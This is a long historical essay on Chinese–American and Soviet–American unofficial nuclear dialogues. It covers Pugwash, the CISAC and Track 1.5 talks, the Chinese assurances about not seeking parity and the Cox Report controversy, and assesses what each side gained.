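The historian Gordon Barrett used Chinese archives to reconstruct the early contacts. According to his *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, high-ranking Communist Party officials helped select the Chinese participants, shape their message and set their objectives. The participants were supposed to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and show solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they may also have been assigned to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

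The officials sometimes spoke for a scientist without involving him. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Frédéric Joliot-Curie each wrote to the geologist Li Siguang about the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. According to Wu's (2023) review of Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, Foreign Ministry officials held many meetings about the manifesto and drafted replies in Li's name, while Li, who was ill, took no part. Russell never received an answer.

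Zhou Peiyuan, the physicist who represented China from 1957 to 1959, talked to other participants without minders or translators and got to know Leo Szilard and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant. Afterwards he gave the Foreign Ministry confidential reports on his conversations and the people he had met. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), a chapter of Barrett's book, concludes that officials expected scientists to act as agents of the state, but that scientists who met foreigners in person had some choice in what they did and how they reported it. Zhou probably had more freedom than Topchiev, who travelled with a KGB man.

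The 1960 Moscow conference was the last that China attended under Mao. Barrett (2022), in *'Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism'*, attributes the change in China's scientific diplomacy that year to domestic politics as well as international events. China was breaking with the Soviet Union, which removed one of its original reasons for attending. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, the Chinese Academy of Sciences shut down and many leading scientists suffered violence.

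Zhou survived, and visitors from the Federation of American Scientists met him again in 1986, when he was 83. They believed that the premier had put him on a private list of people to be protected. *Minding the Gap* (2020) describes how he and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin were central to the efforts to bring China back to Pugwash, which it formally rejoined in 1985. Their friendship kept a channel open for years when the Chinese government did not want to use it.

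### Weapons scientists and the test ban

CISAC's talks with China began in 1988. Its chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, wanted talks like those the committee was already holding with Soviet scientists. *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) traces the arrangement to Frank Press, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and Zhou Guangzhao, a physicist who had worked on China's first nuclear weapons. The Chinese partner, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, drew many of its members from the weapons laboratories.

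Some of these scientists had met Americans before. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recounts that the Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1978. He later arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the test site at Lop Nur. What they learned about the tunnels' geology and depth helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely. The Americans offered expertise in accounting for nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. Yang could hardly have opened a nuclear test site on his own authority, so someone senior must have thought the exchange worthwhile.

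The CISAC talks also helped create a community of Chinese arms control specialists. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether such contacts had changed what China wanted. He distinguished learning, in which a government's basic beliefs about security change, from adaptation, in which it keeps those beliefs but changes its tactics. A government that has adapted may use the vocabulary of arms control fluently and still see other states as it did before.

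The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is a good test of the distinction, because signing it seemed to go against China's military interests. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in test data. China nevertheless held its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the treaty in September. In his 2008 book *Social States*, Johnston argued that China had received no material reward large enough to explain this. He also did not think its leaders had simply been persuaded that the treaty made them safer. He gave most weight to their concern for China's image, since almost every other country supported the ban and China did not want to be blamed for wrecking it.

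That explanation falls between learning and adaptation. The leaders need not have changed their view of nuclear weapons, but they had come to care what a wider group of states thought of China. If Johnston is right, the scientists probably contributed by working out how China could sign without giving up too much. Li Bin once directed the arms control division of a Chinese weapons institute. In an essay in *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), a collection by veterans of the US–China talks, he says that the treaty benefited significantly from official and unofficial contacts between Chinese and American experts. Li was part of that community, and he does not say which decisions the contacts changed.

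Later American experience gives mixed support to Johnston's emphasis on image. Brad Roberts, the collection's editor, thinks China would not want the embarrassment of being the only permanent member of the UN Security Council outside an arms control measure. Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants were "not troubled in the least" about being less open than the other four. Both could be true, because refusing a treaty that everyone else has signed makes a country more conspicuous than refusing to publish warhead numbers, which brings occasional criticism.

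A government that had learned to value the test ban for its own sake should keep to it even when others do not. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and in October 2025 President Trump ordered American nuclear weapons testing to resume (Peach 2026, *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*). If the United States exploded a nuclear device, China's response would be better evidence on Johnston's question than anything its delegates have said about the treaty.

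### Generals, diplomats and the Rocket Force

The Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue brought Americans together with an unusually wide range of Chinese specialists. Roberts, who attended most of its 22 meetings, writes that there were very few official talks on nuclear weapons in those years, so the dialogue was the only channel for most purposes. Participating think tanks included the army's China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies and the Foreign Ministry's China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

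The first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, had 29 Chinese and American participants, who read out formal papers and took questions. After the organisers upgraded the Beijing series in 2009, attendance rose to more than 80. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who took part, describes the Chinese team of that period as covering almost all of China's nuclear policy community. It included serving and retired officers from the General Staff and the military academies, ambassadors who negotiated arms control agreements, weapons scientists and university professors. The hosts also took the Americans to meet senior officials, including General Xiong Guangkai, who had earlier run military intelligence.

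The officers who mattered most to the Americans came from the Second Artillery, the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, which became the Rocket Force at the end of 2015. They did not attend the first few meetings. In the late 2000s they began to sit against the back wall, where they rarely spoke, much like the silent officials at the Moscow meeting of 1967. Later they moved to the conference table and presented papers, first retired officers and then serving ones. Santoro and Gromoll thought some of their papers gave valuable insight into the force's strategy and operations.

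The army decides whether an officer in its nuclear missile force can brief Americans, so the officers' move from the wall to the table shows that it had become more willing to let them speak. It could also withdraw that permission. No one from the Rocket Force attended the last meeting, in Hawaii in 2019, and the Americans never learned why. The army may have been protesting against US sanctions on its weapons-buying department and that department's head, or the officers may have had trouble with visas and border checks. Yao says that American officials had harassed several Chinese participants at airports. The Chinese side said the army would come back if the dialogue resumed.

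### From talking points to open disagreement

It took three to five years for the regulars on both sides to trust each other enough to go beyond their talking points. Language caused part of the delay. When American participants spoke of wanting to "strengthen deterrence", their hosts looked alarmed, because the Chinese understood deterrence to include blackmail, or forcing someone to act through threats. "Strategic stability" was just as troublesome. Americans meant a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first or to race for more weapons, but many Chinese heard a proposal to freeze the balance of power and stop China's rise. To address such misunderstandings, CISAC and its Chinese partners published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms in 2008.

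The Chinese delegates spoke most freely in small groups and during simulated crises. From the late 2000s they also disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. The most revealing argument was over no first use, China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In 2008, according to Roberts, the Americans learned of a high-level review of whether to keep the pledge, abandon it or attach conditions.

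China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was under pressure because the United States was developing accurate conventional missiles that might destroy Chinese nuclear forces. If China waited for a nuclear attack before using its own weapons, it might have little left to retaliate with. Some delegates thought China could not keep the pledge if its nuclear forces were attacked this way. Others raised the legal question of whether the pledge covered Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Delegates reported that China's leaders had kept the pledge and decided to make the existing force better protected and more capable. The leaders reportedly reasoned that a large increase in the number of weapons would contradict China's "peaceful rise".

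Chinese delegates also disagreed about how many weapons their country needed. Some held that China had to be able to "rain thousands" of weapons on the United States. Others thought it was enough that an American president could not be sure of stopping every missile. The second view was closer to Chinese policy at the time, but the Americans learned that the first had supporters.

These disagreements are good evidence that the delegates were not all repeating the same prepared position. Roberts observes that the Chinese, like the Americans, sometimes struggled to balance explaining the official line with giving their own opinions. But open disagreement does not prove that the state had lost control of what they said. China's leaders had apparently settled the 2008 review by the time the Americans heard about it in any detail. The government may also have wanted Americans to hear about it,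 as a warning that a conventional attack on Chinese missiles might bring a nuclear response. Yao says that after several rounds the American team stopped questioning whether the pledge was genuine, though it still doubted that the pledge would hold in extreme circumstances. Santoro and Gromoll describe less change, with Americans continuing to treat the pledge as an unverifiable statement of little value.

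A conversation about satellites is a more convincing example of delegates thinking aloud. Some Chinese participants argued that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because the United States depends on them and would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might in some circumstances justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous, and both sides took the subject more seriously afterwards. Beijing had no obvious reason to invent this misunderstanding.

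Something similar happened in a crisis exercise on North Korea, when the player acting as China's leader avoided a question about what China would do by asking what the Americans recommended. Participants later explained that they had to be careful, because North Korea would be angry if it learned that China was discussing its collapse with the United States. They then added, apparently without planning to, that any American intervention would need limited aims, as in the 1991 Gulf War.

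This openness faded from the early 2010s, when the Americans began to hear more hostility to US alliances. In 2015 Chinese delegates said that American nuclear protection of Japan "molests" Chinese interests. Roberts noticed that Chinese talking points on missile defence echoed Vladimir Putin's attacks. At a smaller Track 2 meeting in Beijing in autumn 2019, Chinese academics made what Santoro and Gromoll call "concerted and coordinated comments" about American military activity near China. Many of these people had known their American counterparts for a decade, and personal trust had made candour possible, but that trust could not keep the talks candid once relations between the governments worsened.

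### Advice Beijing did not take

The Obama administration invited China to begin official talks on strategic stability, and by 2013 it had waited two years for an answer. According to Roberts, it became clear that the Party had rejected the experts' "apparently unanimous advice" to accept. By 2018, in his view, their advice on the subject was "falling on deaf ears". One Chinese participant likewise said that Beijing "was not listening to us".

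The experts seemed to agree, but they had different motives. Some wanted official talks to reduce the risk of nuclear war, while others wanted a better platform for criticising American weapons. It is also unclear how many of them gave the advice. Santoro and Gromoll refer to "several", and elsewhere "numerous", Chinese participants in favour, but not to all of them. Nobody outside China has seen the memos, and experts who met Americans twice a year had an obvious reason to say they had recommended what the Americans wanted.

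The claim is still fairly credible. Participants admitted to foreigners that their own government ignored them, which made them look less influential as advisers. They also supported official talks that might have made their own forum less important. In later years Beijing cited the success of the unofficial dialogue as a reason to refuse official talks.

Beijing had other reasons that the experts could do little about. Senior officials expected the United States to use official talks to demand information about the size of China's nuclear force and its plans. They also feared that formal negotiations would turn the relationship into a copy of the American–Soviet one. Chinese participants argued that trust had to begin with the leaders and work downwards. They pointed to the 1990s exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which had ended in American accusations of spying.

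The state seems to have used the experts' knowledge even when it rejected their advice. In 2016 participants said the army had been told to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations. In September 2020, when a dozen experts from each country met online to review the dialogue, a senior Chinese participant said the government had asked Beijing's think tanks to suggest topics for talks. The Chinese participants at that meeting particularly valued having people who could explain American policy to their leaders.

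So their main role was probably to interpret the United States for leaders who made their own decisions. Velikhov had done this too, but he could also take proposals straight to Gorbachev. Neither Roberts nor Santoro and Gromoll identify a Chinese participant with such access to Xi Jinping. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, thinks it is impossible to know whether the participants could shape their leaders' thinking at all. That may be too pessimistic, since the participants' memos could one day turn up in Chinese archives, but no one can settle the question now.

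The American and Chinese governments held official arms control talks in November 2023, four years after the United States stopped funding the unofficial series. They never held a second round, and in July 2024 China suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The experts had recommended official talks for about a decade, but the 2023 round is weak evidence of their influence, because China agreed to it just before Xi met President Biden in California and had obvious diplomatic reasons to do so.

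### The promise not to seek parity

American officials had worried since at least 2002 that China might try to catch up while the United States and Russia were reducing their forces. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called this a possible "sprint to parity". Chinese participants in the dialogue replied that these fears were unfounded and that Beijing did not and would not seek parity. Li Bin wrote in 2020 that China had no plan to develop parity with the United States.

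The Pentagon put China's stockpile of warheads in the low 200s that year. In June 2021 American researchers published satellite images of more than a hundred new missile silos under construction in China's western desert. The Pentagon's estimate reached 500 operational warheads in 2023. By early 2026 the usual outside estimate was about 600, according to Peach, with 1,000 expected by 2030. China does not publish a figure, so these estimates come from American officials and independent analysts.

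In March 2024 American and Chinese delegates met in Shanghai for the two countries' first detailed unofficial talks on nuclear weapons in five years. About half a dozen American scholars and former officials attended. The Chinese delegation consisted of scholars and analysts, including several retired army officers. David Santoro, who organised the American side, told Reuters the Chinese repeated that they were not interested in parity, "let alone superiority". He summed up their position as "Nothing has changed, business as usual". A second American delegate, Lyle Morris, confirmed Santoro's description in Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024).

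The delegates could have deceived their visitors, or they could have believed what they said without foreseeing or hearing about a decision made above them. The assurance could also still be true, because 600 warheads are far from parity.

### Deception and the security ministry's institute

In his 2022 book *Spies and Lies*, the Australian researcher Alex Joske argues that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, used research institutes and front organisations to mislead influential foreigners about the Communist Party's aims. Its officers posed as scholars, cultivated Western academics and officials, and promoted the idea of China's "peaceful rise". One of the ministry's institutes is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large and respected research centre in Beijing.

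CICIR took part in the nuclear talks, and two of the twelve Chinese experts at the online review in September 2020 worked there. "Peaceful rise" was also the reason delegates gave for the leaders' decision in 2008 against a large increase in warheads. If Joske is right about how the phrase became popular abroad, Americans in the dialogue may have been hearing part of an influence campaign.

Several things count against extending Joske's argument to the parity assurance. American scholars of Chinese think tanks had described CICIR's connection with the ministry in print by 2002, so participants who knew the field could allow for it. Most of the Chinese delegates came from other organisations, including the army and the weapons laboratories, and the assurance did not depend on CICIR. Joske's evidence is also stronger on what the ministry tried to do than on its results. Western governments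 had their own commercial and strategic reasons for hoping that China would rise peacefully, and many would have pursued engagement without encouragement from Chinese intelligence.

One of the two CICIR experts, Liu Chong, has been unusually frank about the arsenal. He attended the Shanghai talks and that September published his impressions in a Chinese magazine article, translated in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. By his account, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could accept being vulnerable to a few Chinese warheads but not to dozens or hundreds. Liu objected that a larger Chinese force would make the relationship more stable. He argued that the United States would have less reason to attack China's nuclear weapons first, because it could not hope to destroy them all, and that China would be no more likely to attack first.

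This is the American theory of strategic stability, which Chinese participants had once resisted as Cold War thinking. In Johnston's terms, Liu's article looks like adaptation, because he had mastered the other side's concept and used it to defend a policy the other side opposed. The argument still has merit, and Western strategists made it about their own forces for decades. Its weakness is that it covers only deliberate attacks. A larger force kept ready to fire on warning of an incoming strike also creates more chances for a false alarm to start a war, and Roberts reports that the US government saw China moving towards such a posture.

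Liu openly defended expansion to his Chinese readers rather than telling them that nothing had changed. His writing was a better guide to Chinese policy than the reassurance given in Shanghai, and an American who ignored him because of his employer would have missed it.

Some delegates may still have been deceiving the Americans, and the likelihood depends on what each of them knew. A university professor would have had no access to production plans, but a Rocket Force officer or a weapons scientist might have had some. Silos visible from space in June 2021 must have been approved well before then, so some people in the Chinese nuclear establishment knew about them when the experts met online in September 2020. Two of the twelve participants came from the academy that designs China's warheads. The published summary does not show that either of them repeated the assurance.

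The Chinese participants also gave warnings that they would probably have left out if they had been coordinating a deception. In 2017 they said that China might have to build up its own forces in response to American missile defences in South Korea. In 2019 they said that American military activity near China's coast could lead to "quantitative adjustments". Several added that, unlike the Soviet Union, China could afford an arms race if it had to.

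### Experts overtaken by their leaders

The 2008 review makes it plausible that the early assurances were sincere. Delegates had heard, or at least told the Americans, that the leadership had considered a much larger force and rejected it. Roberts found that the experts saw China's restrained strategy as deeply rooted and likely to last. An expert who believed that in 2012 could honestly have called fears of a sprint unfounded.

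Xi spoke in 2016 and 2017 of achieving "a great rise in strategic capabilities" and breakthroughs in deterrence. By 2020 Roberts was asking whether the Party or the army was driving nuclear planning, and whether leaders wanted an arsenal that suited their idea of China as a great power. The experts' technical reasoning about how many missiles would survive an attack might matter less to leaders with that aim.

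Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has developed this explanation furthest. In a 2024 study of the political causes of the build-up, he argued that the main impulse came from Xi and those around him, who believed that a larger arsenal would make the United States treat China with more respect and accept its rise. They did not start from a precise military requirement and calculate how many warheads it required. Decisions had also become more centralised and secret under Xi, and experts outside a small circle had fewer chances to question them. Officials and officers had good reason to carry out a vague political instruction energetically, and scholars then had to find a strategic justification for the result.

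Zhao knows many of the experts and has written with Li Bin, which gives him better sources than most foreigners have but may also incline him to think well of his colleagues. He cannot document what Xi said in private, and the build-up also has more ordinary military explanations. Chinese delegates had complained for years that American missile defences and conventional missiles threatened China's ability to retaliate. A planner who took those complaints seriously could have recommended several hundred more warheads without any new political theory.

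His account fits what the Americans saw in the dialogue, where they found real expertise on some technical subjects, but often in very small groups cut off from one another. After the Shanghai talks, a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that unofficial meetings could not replace official ones because nuclear matters were "often highly compartmentalised" within the Chinese government. If so, even an experienced, well-connected and honest delegate might not know how many silos China was building.

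Ignorance does not excuse what the delegates said in March 2024, because the silos had been public knowledge for almost three years. A Chinese specialist might have disputed the Pentagon's count, but he could not reasonably have thought that the force was the same as before. The Chinese delegates in Shanghai did not discuss details of the modernisation programme. They insisted that China's policy had not changed and justified the changes to its forces in general terms, citing American missile defences, better surveillance and stronger alliances. One delegate mentioned studies showing that China's weapons were still vulnerable to an American strike.

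### What the assurance still covers

Taken literally, the delegates' statements about parity have been right. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, about six times the Chinese total. Even if China reaches 1,000 by 2030, it will have well under a third as many as the United States has now. Roberts was worried about the build-up in 2020 but still thought China's leaders had no ambition to match the United States numerically. He expected China to become a "quasi-peer", with a smaller force that could survive an attack and still do enormous damage.

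The word "parity" caused some confusion. The Chinese army's official dictionary defined it as a condition in which each side is vulnerable to the other, whatever their numbers, and China had always wanted parity in that sense. When delegates said China did not seek parity, they were using the American definition, and in one passage Li Bin specified that China could promise not to seek "quantitative" parity. An American who heard the word without that qualifier could easily have thought they were promising to keep China's force small, but nobody had promised that.

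The assurance about a sprint to parity has held up less well. China's stockpile has roughly tripled in about five years, which is fast by any ordinary standard, even if it is still far from parity. The Americans had asked about parity to find out whether China would expand quickly, and on that question the answer misled them.

No single explanation fits every speaker over more than a decade. In the early 2010s, delegates were most likely giving an accurate account of a policy that the leadership later changed. By 2024 the assurance had become a talking point that was literally true but unhelpful on what the Americans most wanted to know. Some better-informed participants may have deliberately deceived the Americans around 2020, but there is no direct evidence of it. The most useful Chinese statements were about what might make China build more weapons, and several of those conditions came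 about.

Chinese participants gave a different account of the arsenal at talks in Shanghai in July 2025, organised by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard researchers and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. They said that people in China now saw the existing force as too small even for minimum deterrence. Peach notes that the amount needed for a minimum is subjective. China could therefore double its arsenal and still say that its policy was the same, but the Americans did at least hear that more growth was likely.

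Unofficial contacts continued into 2026 on less sensitive topics. In July the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, met Chinese experts near Beijing, with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association again among the hosts. NTI (2026) lists the themes as AI in nuclear security, the protection of new kinds of reactor, and international rules, but does not list the size of China's arsenal.

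## What each side gained

By the time the US–China nuclear dialogue ended, some American experts thought China had gained more from it than the United States. Roberts reports their view but leaves the question open. The answer depends on what counts as a gain, because the two sides often wanted different things from the talks.

### Information

Santoro and Gromoll concede that China received more information than it gave. American delegates explained missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and the Nuclear Posture Reviews, in which each administration sets out its nuclear policy. But most of this was already public, while what the Chinese delegates shared was not. Santoro and Gromoll therefore conclude that China "won" on quantity and the United States on significance, so the dialogue was good for both.

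The two men had reasons to conclude that both sides benefited equally. Santoro helped to organise the meetings, and he wrote or co-wrote several of the reports on which the review relies. The two men attribute the conclusion to the Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that ran the talks for most of their duration, and its partners. Santoro repeated it in 2022, explaining that if the talks were to revive, sponsors in both countries needed to know that neither side got more than the other. Since he also thought that nobody could measure the dialogues' real effect, it is hard to see how he could know that the benefits were equal.

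Santoro and Gromoll are right that China mostly heard public information, but a foreign reader cannot learn from a published review which sentences matter or how officials would apply them. They also say that the Chinese disapproved of the 2018 review, which called for new low-yield warheads, and that it was therefore vital to explain the reasoning behind it. If so, the Chinese were getting something they could not have read at home. The United States lost little by this, since it wanted Chinese planners to understand its policy.

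The claim about significance is weaker, because rare information is valuable only if it is true and someone uses it. Some of what the Americans heard was probably accurate, such as the account of the 2008 debate over no first use. The assurances about parity were much less helpful. The US government also did not always act on what it learned. For years American officials told China that US missile defences were not meant to stop a large-scale Chinese attack. Chinese experts explained that this did not reassure them because China was not planning such an attack. It expected to retaliate with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and even a limited defence might stop those. Roberts writes that by 2020 the United States had not adapted its reassurances in response.

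The Soviet Union was as secretive as China, so its scientists also learned more from an open society than they gave back. Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts for basic military statistics. The most reliable information the Americans got in return was seismic data from Kazakhstan, because American seismologists had recorded it themselves. Von Hippel thought the data would be valuable in designing a network to monitor a ban on all but the smallest nuclear tests. American biologists had to rely on Soviet physicians for information about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, and for a time some of the biologists were worse informed than if they had heard nothing.

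### A common vocabulary and more experts

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the two sides needed four to five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms such as "deterrence". According to Santoro, the participants found that they were talking past each other and went back to defining their words. They never settled the meaning of some terms. "Strategic stability", for example, appears in many official documents, including American ones, but Santoro notes that none defines it. China later led a project in which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council compiled a glossary of nuclear terms.

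The American organisers saw this work as preparation for official talks. Those talks hardly happened, so the United States got less from it than it had planned. The vocabulary was useful to the Chinese whether or not official talks followed, because their leaders wanted people who could explain American policy.

China also ended up with more experts. Roberts recalls that in 2004 the Chinese experts could defend their country's policy but knew little about the issues and concepts of the military relationship with the United States. By 2020 they were more numerous and more sophisticated, and many were young or came from institutions new to the subject. The United States had replaced the experts who retired or left the field, but the total had not grown, and the number of American institutions with specialists in the subject had changed little in twenty years. Roberts blames the United States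 for this because it kept calling its relationship with China the most important of the century but didn't pay for the expertise.

It is less clear how much the dialogue itself contributed. China was expanding its arsenal and its universities in the same years and would have needed more nuclear specialists anyway. But the meetings gave Chinese specialists regular practice with well-informed Americans, which they could not easily have got elsewhere. On the American side, Roberts says the process helped newly appointed officials learn the subject quickly.

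The Soviet exchanges trained people too, and Velikhov had set up his committee partly for that purpose. By the late 1980s some of its members were advising the top leadership and had little time for casual discussion. Soviet and American scientists also collaborated more than participants in the US–China dialogue did. At the Moscow forum of February 1987 they agreed to start a journal, *Science & Global Security*, and a five-year joint research project on arms reductions. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official who took part in the US–China dialogue, regretted that the two sides never followed their parallel briefings on missile defence with a joint study.

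### A public platform

In late 1983 Senator Edward Kennedy invited Velikhov to Washington to testify about nuclear winter. Velikhov brought Sergei Kapitsa and a climate modeller, Vladimir Aleksandrov, and also visited Princeton and the headquarters of the Federation of American Scientists. Velikhov's committee sought out American supporters of missile defence as well as opponents. Some of von Hippel's colleagues were surprised that these included Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the American hydrogen bomb and was a leading advocate of Reagan's plan.

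A Soviet scientist spoke in the US Congress against an American weapons programme, which is what critics of these exchanges had feared. Von Hippel saw almost no direct effect on the American debate and gave more weight to an indirect one. American supporters of space defences had argued that the Soviet Union would build its own first if the United States held back. That argument became much weaker once Gorbachev said that he would not compete. So the committee probably changed American opinion more by advising Gorbachev than by addressing Americans.

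The US–China nuclear dialogue offered no comparable public platform, since the meetings were closed to the press and the two sides agreed on a brief news release afterwards. The American complaint was that Chinese experts could use what they had learned there to criticise American policy elsewhere. Roberts writes that some US experts thought China had become able to do this "much more effectively", but he gives no examples and does not say how many people held this view. The view is plausible, since by 2024 Liu Chong could use the American theory of strategic stability to defend a larger Chinese arsenal.

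As the Chinese objection to missile defence became better informed and more precise, it also became more useful to Washington, because it showed which assumption American officials had got wrong. The Americans also used the meetings to deliver messages and to test Chinese reactions to a few ideas. Roberts found that the Chinese heard the American warnings clearly but did not believe the reassurances.

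### Time

Some Americans suspected that China was using the unofficial dialogue to put off the official one. In 2006 Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to start official nuclear talks. The two defence ministries held one meeting of experts at the Pentagon in April 2008. They postponed the next one later that year, when an American arms sale to Taiwan led to a general suspension of military contacts, and never resumed the talks.

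In 2010 the Obama administration tried to make the official channel more attractive by offering China a detailed briefing on the new Nuclear Posture Review, but only government to government. China declined, and Santoro and Gromoll assume it was confident of getting the information elsewhere. After more American requests, the Chinese side began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue. The American organisers did not want their success used as a reason to avoid official talks. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015) subtitled their report on the ninth Beijing round, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue".

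There is good evidence that the Chinese made this argument, but much less that the unofficial dialogue delayed official talks. Beijing had been avoiding official nuclear talks since before the series began. It was reluctant to go ahead with the high-level nuclear dialogue that Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed to hold in 1997. Beijing did not change its mind when the unofficial series stopped, and official talks did not take place until November 2023. The unofficial dialogue probably made it less awkward for Beijing to refuse, because it could point out that the two countries were already talking, but it would most likely have refused anyway.

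Unofficial talks with Soviet scientists on missile defence did not have this problem. The Americans who went to Moscow in December 1967 also hoped to bring about official negotiations, which began less than two years later. The Soviet Union had an arsenal approaching the American one in size and could expect to bargain as an equal, whereas China had far fewer weapons and expected to face demands for information about them. But on biological weapons, the Soviet government may well have gained time from unofficial contacts. While its secret programme continued, respected American scientists were telling colleagues that the official Soviet account of Sverdlovsk was plausible.

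### Why the United States stopped paying

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on 22 meetings over fifteen years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Roberts says the agency ended its support in 2019, while Yao Yunzhu, writing in the same collection, says March 2020. Santoro and Gromoll's account explains the difference. The Chinese side did not hold the Beijing round planned for autumn 2018 and would not commit to one in 2019. The agency then suspended the series but gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule, and they did not.

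Yao lists the reasons the Americans gave their Chinese partners for ending the dialogue. The Chinese organiser had not responded adequately to requests for another Beijing round, and fewer senior people were coming from China. The dialogue had also failed to bring about official talks, which the United States considered more necessary now that China's arsenal was growing and remained secret. Roberts adds reasons from the internal American debate. Each meeting seemed to produce fewer new insights than the last, and the agency wanted to spend its money on dialogues with allies and partners. Officials also thought they had to carry out their threat to end the series if China kept refusing official talks.

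Chinese participants put more of the blame on Washington. Yao says the Chinese side postponed the 2018 meeting because of US sanctions on the army's weapons-buying department. At the online review in September 2020, the Chinese emphasised the Trump administration's combative approach and worried that an unrealistic American wish for official talks had hindered a useful unofficial channel. Roberts adds a reason on the Chinese side that Yao does not mention. The organisers were finding it harder to get approval to hold meetings in Beijing.

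These accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. The American decision made sense as a way to show that the threat had been serious, but it gave Washington little leverage because Beijing cared more about avoiding official talks than about keeping the unofficial ones. It was also badly timed, because researchers found the new missile silos about fifteen months after the March 2020 deadline, when the Americans no longer had a regular meeting at which to ask about them. Even at such a meeting, they might not have received a full answer, judging from the 2024 talks in Shanghai.

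### Weapons knowledge and the Cox Report

The most serious charge against these contacts was that they had helped China build better nuclear weapons. In May 1999 a select committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by the California Republican Christopher Cox, published the declassified version of its report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. Its chapter on warheads, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), alleges that China had stolen classified information on all of the most advanced American thermonuclear warheads. The committee said that China had collected it over two decades through espionage, unclassified publications and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the US weapons laboratories.

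In the 1980s American weapons scientists met their Chinese counterparts with the Energy Department's permission, until the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Contact resumed in 1994, when the US government started a small exchange on arms control with the academy that designs China's warheads.

Scholars at Stanford University responded to the committee that December with *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment edited by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. It found that the committee had offered no evidence that the exchanges passed secrets to China (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). In the chapter on the laboratories, the Livermore physicist Marco Di Capua described a programme that at its peak paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories. A group from the White House and several government departments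 approved every subject in advance. Counterintelligence staff checked the Chinese visitors' backgrounds and questioned American travellers on their return. The visitors could not enter classified areas, except the director's office on formal occasions.

The approved subjects were mostly ways of guarding and accounting for nuclear material, controlling exports and monitoring a test ban. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute outside Beijing and published a bilingual guide to it. Di Capua concluded that none of the discussions came close to information that could have helped China's weapons programme. The Americans had gained more from the 1980s contacts than the committee acknowledged, because they had learned who ran the Chinese programme and how far it had got.

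Wolfgang Panofsky, who had led CISAC into its talks with China, thought that the Cox Committee had counted the harms of scientific contact and ignored the benefits. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, he recalled that his Chinese hosts had been at least as forthcoming as Americans were with Chinese visitors. He also wrote that the Cox Committee's section on the theft of warhead designs quoted remarks Premier Zhu Rongji had made at a meeting Panofsky attended, which was about basic research in particle physics and had nothing to do with weapons.

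According to the Stanford assessment, the nuclear allegations emerged in the last two months of the committee's six-month inquiry, which had begun with satellites and rockets. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, admitted in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the record on these allegations was much thinner than the one on the satellite companies. The Los Angeles Times reported in *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* that two senior Energy Department officials disagreed sharply about the damage from suspected spying at Los Alamos, and that the committee relied heavily on the official with the more alarming assessment.

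The Stanford authors knew the exchanges better than the committee did, but they were not neutral either, because they were defending institutions and programmes in which they had worked. Di Capua was responsible for Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control group, and both May and Panofsky had belonged to CISAC. The authors acknowledged that some of the evidence behind the committee's conclusions might still be classified.

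Other officials confirmed part of what the committee said. In April 1999 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, reported that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *China*. But Tenet's finding was about spying, and it is little evidence of whether authorised exchanges leaked secrets. An intelligence panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, whose conclusions the Stanford paper quotes, could not determine how much China owed to espionage, contact with scientists, published material or its own research. China probably stole some American secrets, but the public evidence does not show that it got them through the laboratory exchanges.

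The accusation alone stopped the work. In February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions came out, a Chinese institute postponed a joint project on using seismic instruments to verify the test ban. The Foreign Ministry's head of arms control cancelled a visit to an American laboratory, saying his presence would inflame passions further.

### Costs to participants

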